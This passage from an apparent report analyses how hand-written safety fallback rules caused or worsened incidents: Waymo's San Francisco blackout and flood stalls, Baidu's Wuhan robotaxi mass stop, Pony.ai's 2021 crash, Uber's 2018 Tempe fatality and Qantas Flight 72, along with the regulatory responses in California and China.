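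The company has also set up an internal alert for a sudden rise in requests about dead signals, so it can respond sooner. Both changes depend on someone recognizing the outage promptly and drawing its boundary correctly. A car with wrong information about the boundary could treat a working signal as dead, which is presumably the mistake the confirmation rule was meant to prevent.

Koopman asked what would have happened in an earthquake. The regional marking only shows whether the signals have lost power. After an earthquake, cars would also encounter rubble, damaged roads and people in the street, each of which could prompt a different request. The cellular network might fail too, and then no number of agents would help. SFMTA adds that gas leaks could start fires and stalled cars could block evacuation routes.

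Waymo would need tests to show that its fleet can cope with such conditions, and it has not published the results of any. Two months before the blackout, Matthew Wansley, a law professor at the Cardozo School of Law, proposed in a paper that regulators require companies to take part in simulated emergencies. San Francisco asked the CPUC for similar measures: emergency plans that grow with the size of the fleet, tabletop exercises with city agencies and, where requested, exercises on the road. A tabletop exercise could reveal an understaffed hotline, but to learn how several hundred cars behave when their requests go unanswered, a company would need to simulate the fleet or deliberately delay its answers on a closed course.

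### What California did

In January 2026, the CPUC asked Waymo about the stalls. Waymo replied that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issues that the commission should address in its current rulemaking. In September, a commissioner proposed a first set of new rules, CPUC's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), which covers exemptions, permits, airports and purpose-built vehicles, but not stalls in emergencies.

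Meanwhile, the commission's staff had approved a large expansion of Waymo's service area. San Diego's transit agency objected, citing the blackout and warning that stalled cars could block streets or trolley tracks. According to CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026), staff set the objection aside because the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), not the commission, has authority over whether the cars can operate safely on public roads. Staff did ask Waymo how it protects riders during "operational disruptions", and the company described its response teams and its communication with riders.

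In April 2026 the DMV adopted new rules for driverless vehicles, and the emergency provisions took effect on 1 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements* (2026). Companies must respond to calls from first responders within 30 seconds. Sierra Daily News reports that local officials can declare an area off limits, and companies then have two minutes to direct their cars to leave it. The rules also expand the reporting of immobilized vehicles. According to CDLLife, the DMV can now limit the size of a company's fleet and where, how fast and in what weather it operates.

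A 2024 state law already required the 30-second answer by July 2026, so the DMV's rules are not simply a response to the blackout. The rules would have dealt directly with the 53-minute hold. The two-minute rule would have been less useful on 20 December, because a car that is waiting for an agent, or is stuck behind one that is, cannot leave just because the company tells it to.

### The Fourth of July

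The first large test came on 4 July 2026, three days after the emergency rules took effect. Popa (2026), in *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4*, reports that dozens of Waymo cars stalled in gridlock after the fireworks at the Golden Gate Bridge. Several ran out of charge, and crews had to tow them away. One resident sat in traffic for two hours.

There is no sign that the confirmation rule or another fallback maneuver caused this. The streets were jammed for everyone, and a car without charge cannot carry out any rule. The blackout update was irrelevant because dead signals were not the problem. Waymo would have done better to send cars with low batteries to charge before the show ended, or to keep part of the fleet away from the bridge. However, some cars may have been waiting for remote advice before their batteries ran out, and Waymo has not published an account that rules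 this out.

At least two other cars drove over lit fireworks that evening, and one of them caught fire. They kept going when they should have stopped, so no fallback maneuver was involved. Either the software did not detect the fireworks or it did not treat them as a reason to stop.

### The November floods

A fallback rule probably played a part when Waymo cars blocked traffic in San Francisco on 18 November 2026, as a storm flooded several districts. On Oak Street, water spouting from manhole covers had flooded two lanes. A Waymo car stopped in front of the water and blocked one of the only lanes still passable, according to *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (Barmann, 2026). *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that several of the company's cars caused jams because they could not get through flooded streets.

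This looks much like the December failure. A car met something its software could not handle and stopped in traffic. It is unknown whether the car had asked for help or how long an answer took. Stopping was easier to defend here than at a dead signal, because a car that drives into deep water endangers its passengers, and Waymo had issued a recall over floodwater earlier in the year. But the car was blocking a lane that human drivers on Oak Street needed.

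Waymo responded faster this time. It had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet in advance, and it paused service at about 11 a.m., according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026). Five days later it paused service again before more storms arrived, according to ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026). Pausing before a storm is close to what Koopman had recommended after the blackout, and it limits the damage whatever rule the cars follow. It does not work for an earthquake, which comes without a forecast, while the whole fleet is on the road.

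### The recall over hand signals

On 19 November 2026, the day after the flood, Waymo filed two recalls. Each covers all 4,488 of its cars, according to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. One concerns cars that entered closed freeway lanes. The other concerns intersections where a person directs traffic. Some cars at these intersections failed to stay stopped when police signaled them to.

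The cars were driving normally, so this was not a fallback failure. They moved when they should have waited, the opposite of what happened in the blackout. They failed either to recognize a person's gestures or to obey them, and the public accounts do not establish which. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, sees this as part of a wider difficulty, because driving depends on waves, nods and improvised arrangements as well as written rules.

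The recall bears on Waymo's fix for blackouts, an update that makes cars cross dark intersections more decisively and with fewer checks by remote staff. When signals fail across a city, police officers direct traffic by hand, as they did on 20 December. Remote staff might have noticed an officer holding up a hand, so cars that get less of their help have to be better at spotting officers themselves. Nobody has reported that the update caused the problem behind the recall.

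## Baidu, March 2026: more than 100 cars stopped in Wuhan traffic

Three months after the San Francisco blackout, more than 100 driverless taxis stopped in traffic in Wuhan, a large city in central China. They belonged to Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese internet company Baidu. Some stopped on elevated expressways, where drivers do not expect a stationary car and passengers have nowhere to walk.

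### The evening of 31 March

Wuhan police began receiving reports of blocked roads at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin Global's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). A traffic officer quoted in Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) said at least 100 cars were affected. Some stood in fast lanes or in the middle of elevated roads with their hazard lights flashing, TechNode reported, and the stalled cars led to several rear-end collisions. Police reported no injuries. By the early hours of 1 April, officers and Apollo Go staff had gotten all the stranded passengers out.

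*Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) reports that passenger Lu Guanggu's car stopped abruptly on an elevated section of the Third Ring Road. Nobody answered his calls to customer service. About half an hour later, an automated voice message in the car gave a "network issue" as the cause. His trip, which normally takes 20 minutes, took nearly two hours. Lu could open the doors but stayed inside because of the heavy traffic. Other passengers also stayed inside and called the police, so the passengers described as "trapped" in press reports were mostly kept in their cars by traffic rather than locked doors.

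Another passenger had an easier time, according to an account quoted in *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial technology site 金融科技日报. The car turned a corner and stopped. The screen displayed a message citing an abnormality in the driving system and promising staff in about five minutes. After ten minutes the passenger pressed the SOS button and reached an agent within seconds. The agent blamed a network fault and offered a refund, and the passenger opened the door and left.

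One passenger pressed the emergency button several times and was cut off each time, then made more than 20 calls before customer service answered, according to 凤凰网科技's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026).

### What stopped the cars

The police's preliminary finding was a "system failure", which leaves most possible causes open. EVMagz reported that customer service agents told local media about network abnormalities, but one agent contacted for City News Service's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers* said they knew of no widespread fault. On 2 April, a Wuhan transport official promised that the findings of an investigation would be made public. Bloomberg reported on 24 July, in The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026), that neither the government nor Baidu had disclosed details of the cause. In early September, 金融科技日报 wrote that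 Baidu had still not explained what went wrong or what it had changed.

Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that a breakdown in communication between the cars and Baidu's back-end system was more likely than a failure of the driving software. Industry insiders told the Chinese outlet The Paper that a safety self-check had probably halted the cars. By July, 数智研究社's commentary *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) was stating as fact that the loss of the cars' link to the cloud had triggered a stop under their "minimal risk strategy". This explanation is plausible, but it is still an inference, because the commentary gave no source and nobody had published new evidence since April.

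The passengers' accounts support part of it. A car on an elevated expressway seldom needs a remote worker's advice, so the cars that stopped there, unlike some of Cruise's stalled cars, were probably not waiting for any. The fault itself seems to have stopped them. At least one car could still make a call, since its passenger reached an agent within seconds. Unless emergency calls use a separate connection, a general failure of the mobile network is unlikely, and the trouble was more probably in Baidu's own servers or software.

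That still leaves several possibilities. The cars may have stopped because they lost contact with the servers. They may have acted on a mistaken command or bad data from the servers. Or a fault in the onboard software, perhaps from an update, may have made many cars register an internal failure at the same time. The message about an abnormal driving system fits an onboard fault slightly better than a lost link, and the same passenger recalled that the ride had been jerky from the start. This is weak evidence, since a company may show one message for every kind of fault.

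The number of stalled cars doesn't show why they stopped, either. According to Bloomberg, hundreds of Baidu robotaxis later came off Wuhan's streets for the safety review, but nobody has published how many were driving at nine that evening. If many other cars kept going, a lost link alone cannot explain why these stopped.

In any of these cases, the cars were almost certainly following a hand-written rule when they stopped. A learned component that misread the street would be unlikely to halt 100 cars in different places at about the same time.

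### The same stop on a slow street and on a fast road

Stopping in lane can be reasonable on a slow city street, where drivers behind have time to react and passengers can step onto a sidewalk. It becomes much more dangerous as traffic speed increases, because the distance a driver needs to stop is *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*), where *v* is speed, *t* is reaction time and *a* is the deceleration from braking.

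The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose a van swerves around a stopped robotaxi, and the driver behind the van first sees the robotaxi when it is 50 meters away. The driver reacts in 1.5 seconds and then brakes at 6 meters per second squared, which is hard braking on a dry road.

| Speed of the driver behind | Distance needed to stop | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h (19 mph) | 18 m | Stops with 32 m to spare |
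| 60 km/h (37 mph) | 48 m | Stops with 2 m to spare |
| 80 km/h (50 mph) | 74 m | Hits the robotaxi at about 62 km/h |

Going from 60 to 80 km/h turns a near miss into a severe crash. Drivers may also react more slowly at night, because they have to realize that the car with the flashing lights isn't moving. With a reaction time of 2.5 seconds, the middle of Exponent's estimate for an unexpected hazard at night, a driver going 60 km/h hits the robotaxi at 48 km/h, while a driver going 30 km/h stops with more than 20 meters to spare.

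Rescue is also harder on an elevated road. Crews can reach a stopped car only by the ramps, and a long queue of traffic behind it may block their way. The passenger whose car had just turned a corner could walk away, but Lu had to choose between staying in a stationary car and stepping out into fast traffic.

Stopping in a fast lane is defensible if the car has lost the ability to drive, which is when Cruise's scheme prescribed it. But losing a data link does not damage the cameras, steering or brakes, so a car that has lost only its link could drive on to the next exit if the expressway has no shoulder. At 60 km/h, an exit two kilometers away is two minutes' drive. Nobody could help the car remotely during that time, which is a risk, but surely a smaller one than standing in the lane for an hour or more.

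An engineer could write this distinction into a rule fairly easily, because the car's map can store the road type. The software would still have to distinguish a lost connection from a serious fault in the car.

### Whether the cars could have pulled over

Lu's ride is the best evidence that at least one car could have left the traffic lanes. He told Wang that his car pulled off the main carriageway, but only after the in-car SOS system responded. The car could therefore move, steer and brake by then.

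It is unclear what was controlling the car at that point. If the onboard software drove it to the side, the car may have been able to pull over all along, and a rule may have kept it in the lane until somebody answered. If a remote worker steered it, pulling over required a connection, and without one the car could only stop in its lane. A temporary fault may also have cleared by itself. Only Baidu's logs could show which happened, and one passenger's experience may not apply to the other cars. Crews towed some of them away, according to TechNode.

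Zhu thought the cars should ideally have been able to pull over to the roadside. Chinese regulators also treat this as achievable. A draft of Shanghai's testing rules, 上海市经济和信息化委员会's *上海市智能网联汽车测试与示范实施办法（修订稿）*, requires a Level 4 car to have a minimal risk strategy that can include changing lanes, and backup control links if it has no safety officer on board.

The insiders quoted in The Paper defended the stop as an active safety measure and compared it to Waymo's stall in December 2025. The comparison is loose because Waymo's cars were waiting for overloaded staff at traffic lights that had gone out, where every driver has to stop, whereas no driver should stop in the middle of a ring road.

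### The freeze on permits

Apollo Go suspended its service throughout Wuhan on 1 April. Later that month, three national agencies, including the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), met with officials from cities with robotaxis or pilot projects. The agencies called on local governments to review their programs fully and monitor safety more closely.

Bloomberg reported on 29 April that China had also stopped issuing new permits for Level 4 vehicles, which prevented companies from adding robotaxis to their fleets, starting test projects or expanding to new cities (*China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*, The Star). The report relied on unnamed people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not immediately verify it (*China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage Bloomberg News reports*, The Standard). Regulators had paused permits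 because of Baidu once before, in late 2024, after Wuhan residents protested that robotaxis would take taxi drivers' jobs.

Services that already had permits could continue outside Wuhan, and Baidu's rivals Pony AI and WeRide said theirs were operating normally. The freeze kept fleets from growing while regulators investigated, but by itself it did not change how cars already on the road would respond to a similar failure.

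The industry-wide review ended in late June, and Bloomberg reported on 24 July that some cities were gradually issuing permits again. Momenta received one of the first, for trials in Shenzhen. Baidu's cars began reappearing in Wuhan in early July, some with safety drivers. By 3 August people could order rides in three districts, 凤凰网科技 reported.

Industry analysts told 金融科技日报 that this was a small trial, not a full return. The cars were mostly on suburban roads, away from the crowded center and the main roads. That is a sensible precaution whether or not Baidu has fixed the fault, because a car that stops on a quiet road has fewer vehicles behind it.

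Regulators may have learned the cause privately and shared it with other companies. If not, Pony AI and WeRide have no good way to check their own cars for the same weakness, and they have less information than Cruise's competitors got from its heavily redacted reports.

### An onboard fallback without a network

China issued its first mandatory safety standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems, GB 44721-2026, on 30 July. It takes effect on 1 July 2027, according to *《智能网联汽车 自动驾驶系统安全要求》强制性国家标准正式发布* (2026) by the state broadcaster's 央视新闻. The outage may have influenced how the standard treats remote help, but it did not prompt the standard itself. MIIT had started work on it in 2025, and *China drafts new safety standards for autonomous driving systems* (2026) described a draft in February.

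EVMagz reported that an earlier draft permitted remote assistance for Level 4 cars. The draft of 16 June added, or at least spelled out, a limit. *Lidar mandate in China's first L3/L4 self-driving standard for 2027 debunked* (Ian, 2026) reports that a Level 4 system may not rely on remote assistance to perform the driving task. According to 数智研究社, if communications are unstable or remote assistance fails, the draft also requires the onboard system to carry out a reasonable control strategy itself and not leave the problem to remote staff.

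According to MIIT's summary, the final standard sets requirements for when a minimal risk strategy begins and how a car carries it out. TechNode reports that the standard also covers remote assistance. Neither account includes the June wording about lost communications.

Even that wording might not have prevented the stall in Wuhan. If the analysts are right, each car detected a lost link and responded on its own by stopping. The June text makes the onboard system responsible for the response, but as described, it does not specify whether stopping in the fast lane of an expressway counts as "reasonable".

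The more general requirement that the system be at least as safe as a competent and attentive driver may be more useful here, because such a driver keeps driving when their phone loses its signal on a ring road. *China Unveils First Mandatory Standards for L3, L4 Autonomous Driving* (Xiao and Ge, 2026) reports that carmakers must also submit a safety file that identifies risks and describes how they have reduced them. An examiner could use that file to ask what a whole fleet does when its servers fail. A track test of one car can show where it stops, but not how 100 such stops would affect a city's traffic. The transition period in the June draft gives already approved models about a year longer to comply.

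Shanghai deals more directly with recovering stranded cars. Its final testing rules, in force since 30 October 2026, require companies to send staff to a stranded driverless car within 15 minutes, according to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an online guide to the country's rules. The earlier draft allowed two hours, about as long as the worst waits in Wuhan.

The Shanghai rules also set a default of one remote safety officer per car, which companies can reduce with approval to one for every three. That ratio would make a backlog like the one in San Francisco much less likely than Waymo's one agent for every 43 cars, but remote officers can do little for a car they cannot reach. The company then has to rely on its field crews. If each crew can get to only one car in 15 minutes, reaching every car within that time in a stall on the scale of Wuhan's would require about 100 crews.

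## Pony.ai 2021, Uber 2018 and Qantas 2008: safety rules that created the danger

Baidu has not said which rule stopped its cars in Wuhan or what triggered it. Official reports describe both the rule and the trigger for three other incidents: a Pony.ai test car that shut down while moving, an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian, and a Qantas airliner that suddenly pitched its nose down. The role of machine learning differs between them. Uber's car very probably relied on it to recognize objects. Pony.ai traced its crash to an error in ordinary program code. The airliner's flight control logic dates from the early 1990s, and engineers specified all of it by hand.

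### Pony.ai: a false alarm about the car's location

On 28 October 2021, a Pony.ai test car was driving in Fremont, California, with nobody on board. A diagnostic program reported that the car's location data did not match, and the automated driving system shut itself down. Less than two and a half seconds later, the car hit a street sign on the median. The crash damaged the front of the car but injured nobody. The car had just turned right, according to Claims Journal, or was changing lanes, according to Pandaily's *Pony.ai to Issue Autonomous Driving Recall in U.S* (2022). Both may be true, since drivers often change lanes right after a turn.

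The location data were fine, and Pony.ai attributed the false alarm to rounding in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2022). Computers store most fractions only approximately, as floating-point numbers, so two calculations of the same quantity can differ in the last digits. In many programming languages, for example, 0.1 + 0.2 gives 0.30000000000000004, so a test of whether it equals 0.3 fails. Programmers usually guard against this by ignoring differences below a set tolerance. A tolerance of a centimeter would do no harm for a car's position. Pony.ai has not published its code, so it is unclear whether the check had no tolerance or the wrong one.

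The check rested on the assumption that any mismatch it reported was real, and the response on the assumption that a car with unreliable location data should stop driving itself. The second assumption is partly reasonable, because an error of a few feet could put the car in oncoming traffic. But shutting down the driving system removes the steering along with the suspect data. In a test car, a safety driver can take the wheel, but NHTSA confirmed that this car was in driverless mode that day. Pony.ai may have carried the response over from its supervised tests, though it does not say so in the filing.

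Pony.ai wrote that the car's momentum carried it into the sign, which suggests that nothing was steering it. The company did not give the car's speed or say whether it braked. At an assumed 20 mph, moderate braking at 0.4 g would have stopped the car in about 33 feet, while coasting for two and a half seconds would have carried it more than 70. A separate system for making a controlled stop, which J3016 calls a failure mitigation strategy, might therefore have prevented the crash even without steering. The car either had no such system or had one that did not work well enough.

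Pony.ai corrected the code the same evening and installed the correction in all affected cars the next day. The company describes a change only to the check. In the same filing, it identifies the safety risk as a shutdown while the vehicle is moving, which a false alarm from any other check could presumably still cause. The company may also have changed the shutdown response without reporting it.

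It also called the combination of circumstances "very rare". The fault caused a crash within 16 weeks of the first affected software version, dated 9 July, and only three cars were running the affected software at the time. One crash is not enough to estimate the true rate, but such a short record gives little support for calling the combination very rare.

Nobody has published an independent analysis of the crash, so the company's explanation, a coding error in one diagnostic check, is the official one. In February 2022 NHTSA told Pony.ai that it believed there was a safety defect and asked for a recall filing, which Pony.ai submitted a week later. The agency's letter acknowledging the recall, *Software Error May Cause ADS Shutdown* (2022), also refers to a software error in its subject line. Claims Journal reported that NHTSA called this the first recall of an automated driving system and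 opened a review of whether Pony.ai had reported the crash promptly and accurately.

### Uber: 5.6 seconds in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV that Uber had converted for testing was driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, at about 45 mph. A 49-year-old woman was pushing a bicycle across the road, far from any crosswalk. The SUV hit her at 39 mph, and she died at the scene.

Uber relied on the operator behind the wheel to take over in an emergency, so the car's fallback was a person. The timeline below comes from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). In it, "Other" means an object the software could not identify.

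| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label for the pedestrian | Predicted path or response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | Not in the SUV's path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Traveling along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and traveling along the left lane |
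| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Traveling along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the SUV's lane; the software plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the SUV's path, too late to steer around; a one-second delay begins |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | The delay ends, an alert sounds and the software plans a gradual slowdown |
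| 0.02 | 39.0 | | The operator takes the steering wheel |

The SUV slowed slightly before the delay ended because it was preparing to turn right at the next intersection, not because of the pedestrian.

### How a new label erased her track

Radar detected the woman from about 350 feet away, and the system tracked an object at her position until the crash. But it never labeled her a pedestrian and did not predict that she would cross in front of the SUV.

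The software predicted an object's path from its previous positions and a typical goal for that type of object. A vehicle's goal, for example, was normally to continue along its lane. Whenever the object's label changed, the software discarded the earlier positions and treated the object as new. Without a history, it usually predicted that the woman would stay where she was. When she kept the label of vehicle or bicycle long enough, the software applied that type's goal and predicted that she would travel up the left lane, parallel to the SUV. Both predictions left the SUV's lane clear.

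The unstable labels very probably came from a learned component, though the NTSB mentions machine learning only in general terms and does not describe how the classifier worked. The rules that discarded an object's track whenever its label changed and treated unidentified objects as stationary look hand-written, as does the list of goals, which did not include crossing the street outside a crosswalk. Even a correct label might not have been enough, because the software could predict such a crossing only if it had continuously classified someone as a pedestrian and measured their velocity.

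The software could probably have avoided the crash if it had kept the woman's earlier positions, even with every label still wrong. She was about 10 feet from the median curb when radar first detected her. At 3.9 seconds before impact, she was entering the left through lane, about 20 feet from the curb by the NTSB's lane widths, so she was crossing the road at roughly 6 feet per second. If she continued in a straight line at that speed, she would enter the SUV's lane about 1.6 seconds before the SUV arrived and still be there when it did. The SUV was 243 feet away at the 3.9-second mark and could have stopped with ordinary braking of less than 0.3 g. Real tracks are noisier than this, but there was plenty of room for error.

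Uber's omission of people crossing in the middle of a block is hard to defend. The company trained its operators to watch for these pedestrians, and operators told investigators that they encountered them routinely. Uber's test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times.

### What the braking rules added

When the software finally recognized the danger, another set of hand-written rules took effect. Uber defined an emergency as any situation where avoiding a collision required braking harder than 0.71 g or increasing the braking faster than a set limit. In that case, the system held back braking for one second, a step Uber called *action suppression*. During that second, the system checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path, and the operator was supposed to take over.

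After the one second had passed, the car braked if braking within the limits could still prevent the collision. If not, it sounded an alert and slowed gradually. It was designed never to use its maximum braking just to make a crash less severe.

Removing only the one-second delay, the most conspicuous of these rules, would have changed little, and the other restrictions mattered more. Avoiding the collision already required harder braking than the limits allowed, so without the delay the system would only have sounded its alert and begun its gradual slowdown a second earlier. Based on the speeds in the timeline, the SUV was about 73 feet from the woman when the delay began. The table gives rough estimates of how different responses would have turned out from that distance, assuming that the brakes responded instantly.

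| Response 1.2 seconds before impact | Speed on reaching her |
|---|---|
| What happened | 39 mph |
| Brake at once, within both of Uber's limits | About 31 to 35 mph |
| Brake at once at 0.71 g, with no limit on how fast braking builds up | About 18 mph |
| Brake at once at 0.92 g, which police found the SUV could achieve | Stops about 5 feet short |

If the brakes lagged by 0.2 seconds, the last result would become an impact at about 15 mph, which would still have been far more survivable than one at 39 mph.

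Volvo's simulations suggest that late, hard braking could have worked. The SUV came with Volvo's automatic emergency braking, which Uber disabled while its own system was driving. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's path and found that its emergency braking would have started 1.4 seconds before impact. In 17 of them the car missed her, because slowing down gave her time to walk clear. In the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph. The simulations assumed that the sensors worked ideally, so the real system might have done somewhat worse.

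The NTSB concluded that an attentive human driver had to brake fully about two seconds before impact, which is roughly the time the SUV needed to stop. But a car braking to a stop covers only half the distance it would have covered in the same time at its original speed, so in theory braking a little over one second before impact was enough.

The failure to predict her path and the braking rules therefore contributed to the crash in different ways. If the software had predicted her path at 3.9 seconds, it could have braked normally, and the emergency rules would not have applied. Instead, it detected the danger so late that only hard braking could help, which the rules prohibited.

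### Why Uber held back the brakes

Uber told investigators that it introduced the delay because false alarms could make the car brake hard unnecessarily. Between September 2016 and the Tempe crash, Uber's test cars were in 37 crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the Uber car from behind. The NTSB does not say how many of those 25 followed unnecessary braking, but Uber had reason to worry about it.

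The NTSB accepted that briefly suppressing a maneuver can be reasonable in a system still under development. It objected to combining this with a design that did not brake hard when a crash was unavoidable, and to switching off Volvo's system without matching its abilities. Uber had disabled Volvo's system because the two sets of radars could interfere with each other and the brakes could not prioritize competing commands.

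After the crash, Uber gradually removed the delay, allowed emergency braking to reduce the severity of a crash, and let braking build up four times as fast. It reported no increase in false alarms. This suggests the delay had been unnecessary, although Uber was by then testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop, where false alarms may be rarer. Uber also fixed the radar problem and left Volvo's emergency braking on.

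Uber simulated the crash with its September 2018 software, which identified the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time. But the company had changed both its object recognition and its rules by then, so the result does not show which change would have saved her.

### The operator as fallback

All of these restrictions on braking relied on an attentive operator, but the operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down 23 times in the three minutes before the crash and last looked up about one second before impact.

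Uber's system also did not alert the safety driver when it began to suppress braking, even though the delay was partly meant to let her take over. The alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for anyone to respond. When the system had disengaged with an alert earlier in the trip, she took control three seconds later. Pony.ai's car hit the sign less than three seconds after its shutdown, so even a safety driver might not have prevented that crash.

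Uber had also removed some of the protection against a distracted operator. It put two people in each car until the autumn of 2017, when it gave both jobs to one person. Cameras in the cars recorded the operators, but Uber seldom reviewed the video.

The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of protection against their complacency as contributing causes, along with the pedestrian's crossing while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. Its findings included the braking rules and the software's failure to recognize her as risks that Uber had not managed properly. This focus on supervision makes sense for a test program, where everyone expected the software to fail sometimes, but the timeline is more useful to the designer of a driverless car, which has no operator.

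### Qantas Flight 72: protection against a stall that was not happening

On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 with 315 people on board was flying from Singapore to Perth at 37,000 feet when its nose suddenly dropped. Almost everyone who was not strapped in hit the ceiling. The flight control computers had pitched the aircraft down to prevent a stall, although it was flying normally. A second, weaker drop followed less than three minutes later, and the crew diverted to Learmonth in Western Australia.

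At least 110 passengers and nine crew members were injured, 12 of them seriously, according to *In-flight upset* (2011), the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report. More than 60 passengers had been sitting with their seat belts unfastened.

A wing stalls, losing much of its lift, when it meets the air at too steep an angle. This angle, called the *angle of attack*, is normally a few degrees in cruise. If the A330's computers calculate that the angle is dangerously high, they push the nose down without waiting for the pilots. Two such mechanisms acted together on Flight 72 and moved the elevators, the control surfaces on the tail, by 10 degrees. For about 1.8 seconds, the captain's control stick had no effect on the aircraft's pitch.

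### The 1.2-second rule

The aircraft had three units that supplied the angle of attack, each with its own sensor. For most measurements, the computers used the middle of the three values, so that a single faulty unit could not distort the result. This method was unsuitable for the angle of attack because sensors 2 and 3 sat close together on the right side of the fuselage. When the aircraft slipped sideways through the air, both could be wrong in the same way, making the middle value wrong even if the left sensor was correct. The computers therefore averaged the values from units 1 and 2 and used all three only as a check.

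The check ran 25 times a second. If unit 1 or 2 differed too much from the middle value, the computers ignored the current readings and used the last good value for 1.2 seconds, then accepted the next readings without comparing them. If a unit stayed wrong for more than one second without a break, the computers rejected it for the rest of the flight.

The rule normally worked, because a brief spike in the data ended long before the 1.2 seconds were up, and a lasting fault led to permanent rejection. But it had a gap, which Airbus reconstructed by simulation after the accident. The times in the table start at the first false reading.

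| Time | Unit 1 | Value the computers used |
|---|---|---|
| Before | Correct | 2.3° |
| 0 s | A false spike begins | 2.3°, held in memory |
| Before 1 s | The spike ends, too soon for permanent rejection | 2.3°, held in memory |
| 1.2 s | A second spike gives 50.6° | (50.6° + 2.3°) / 2 ≈ 26° |
| About 1.6 s | The second spike ends | Falls gradually from 26° |

The gradual fall in the last row came from another safeguard, a limit on how fast the value could change, which was meant to keep a sudden false reading from having much effect. The computers did not apply this limit to the first reading after the hold, so the value jumped to 26 degrees at once. The limit then applied again and slowed the return to the correct value, which prolonged the nose-down command.

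The spikes came from unit 1, which had begun to send bad data two minutes earlier. It had probably labeled one measurement as another, for example by sending some other quantity as an angle of attack. The ATSB could not find out why. It judged most possible triggers unlikely, including a software bug and electromagnetic interference, but could not confirm or rule out a high-energy particle striking a chip. The unit's built-in tests did not flag the spikes as invalid.

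### Why Airbus wrote the rule that way

Airbus added the 1.2-second hold when it redesigned the filter to fix an earlier problem. It had planned to use the filter from its smaller A320, but during a test flight in December 1991, two sensors on one side temporarily gave wrong readings and the computers rejected the correct sensor on the other side.

The computers accepted a fresh reading at the end of the hold because Airbus considered 1.2 seconds the longest an aircraft could safely rely on an old value while maneuvering. If a new spike could have extended the hold, a series of spikes might have kept the computers on outdated data through a real stall. The designers prevented this by making the computers take a new reading, but did not have them check it.

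The filter's designers assumed that no fault in a single unit could get past it. Airbus knew that spikes occurred, but had seen very few on any one flight. The manufacturer had not listed repeated spikes in its analysis of how the units could fail. Airbus's safety assessment did identify the harmful outcome, a nose-down command that the crew could not counteract. But the only cause it found was two units giving wrong data at the same time, which Airbus calculated would happen less than once in a billion flight hours.

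Airbus had also limited what the protection could do near the ground. Below 500 feet, one of its two mechanisms required a high angle of attack for two seconds, but a unit that stayed wrong was excluded after one second, before it could trigger the mechanism. The other mechanism worked only at high speed with the flaps and landing gear retracted. The ATSB concluded that the fault was very unlikely to have caused anything worse than what happened on Flight 72.

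### How rare the pattern was

This was the only such accident in over 28 million flight hours on the A330 and its sister model, the A340. The accident's effects were classed as "hazardous", and certification guidance allowed failures of that kind up to about once in 10 million hours. The aircraft met that limit even with the fault. Airbus had set a stricter target of less than once in a billion hours. If the true rate had been one in a billion, the chance of seeing at least one case in 28 million hours would have been about 3%, so the aircraft probably missed that target.

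The accident was rare almost entirely because this kind of data fault was rare. The ATSB counted only three cases in more than 128 million hours of operation. Once a unit had developed the fault, the dangerous timing was not so unusual, since Flight 72 pitched down twice within five minutes of the first bad data. But the same unit had also malfunctioned on the same aircraft in September 2006, causing false stall warnings for half an hour without affecting the flight path. The filter evidently blocked most of the spikes on both flights.

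A rate per flight hour is therefore a poor guide to the risk once the fault has begun. The crew of Flight 72 had about two minutes in which switching off the air data part of unit 1 would have prevented the first drop, but they received no message to do so. Airbus issued a new procedure within days. In the third case, on another Qantas A330 that December, the crew switched off the air data part after 28 seconds, which removed the danger of a false nose-down command. The procedure did not stop the unit's faulty inertial data, such as pitch, so Airbus revised it in January 2009.

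### How the ATSB allotted the cause

The ATSB, which does not assign blame, listed the gap in the filter as a contributing factor and rated it a significant safety issue, the highest rating it gave to anything in the accident. Other contributing factors included the faulty unit, the tests that failed to flag its data, and the unfastened seat belts. The ATSB also found that Airbus had not fully considered the effects of frequent spikes when it developed the software, although its methods met the industry standards of the time.

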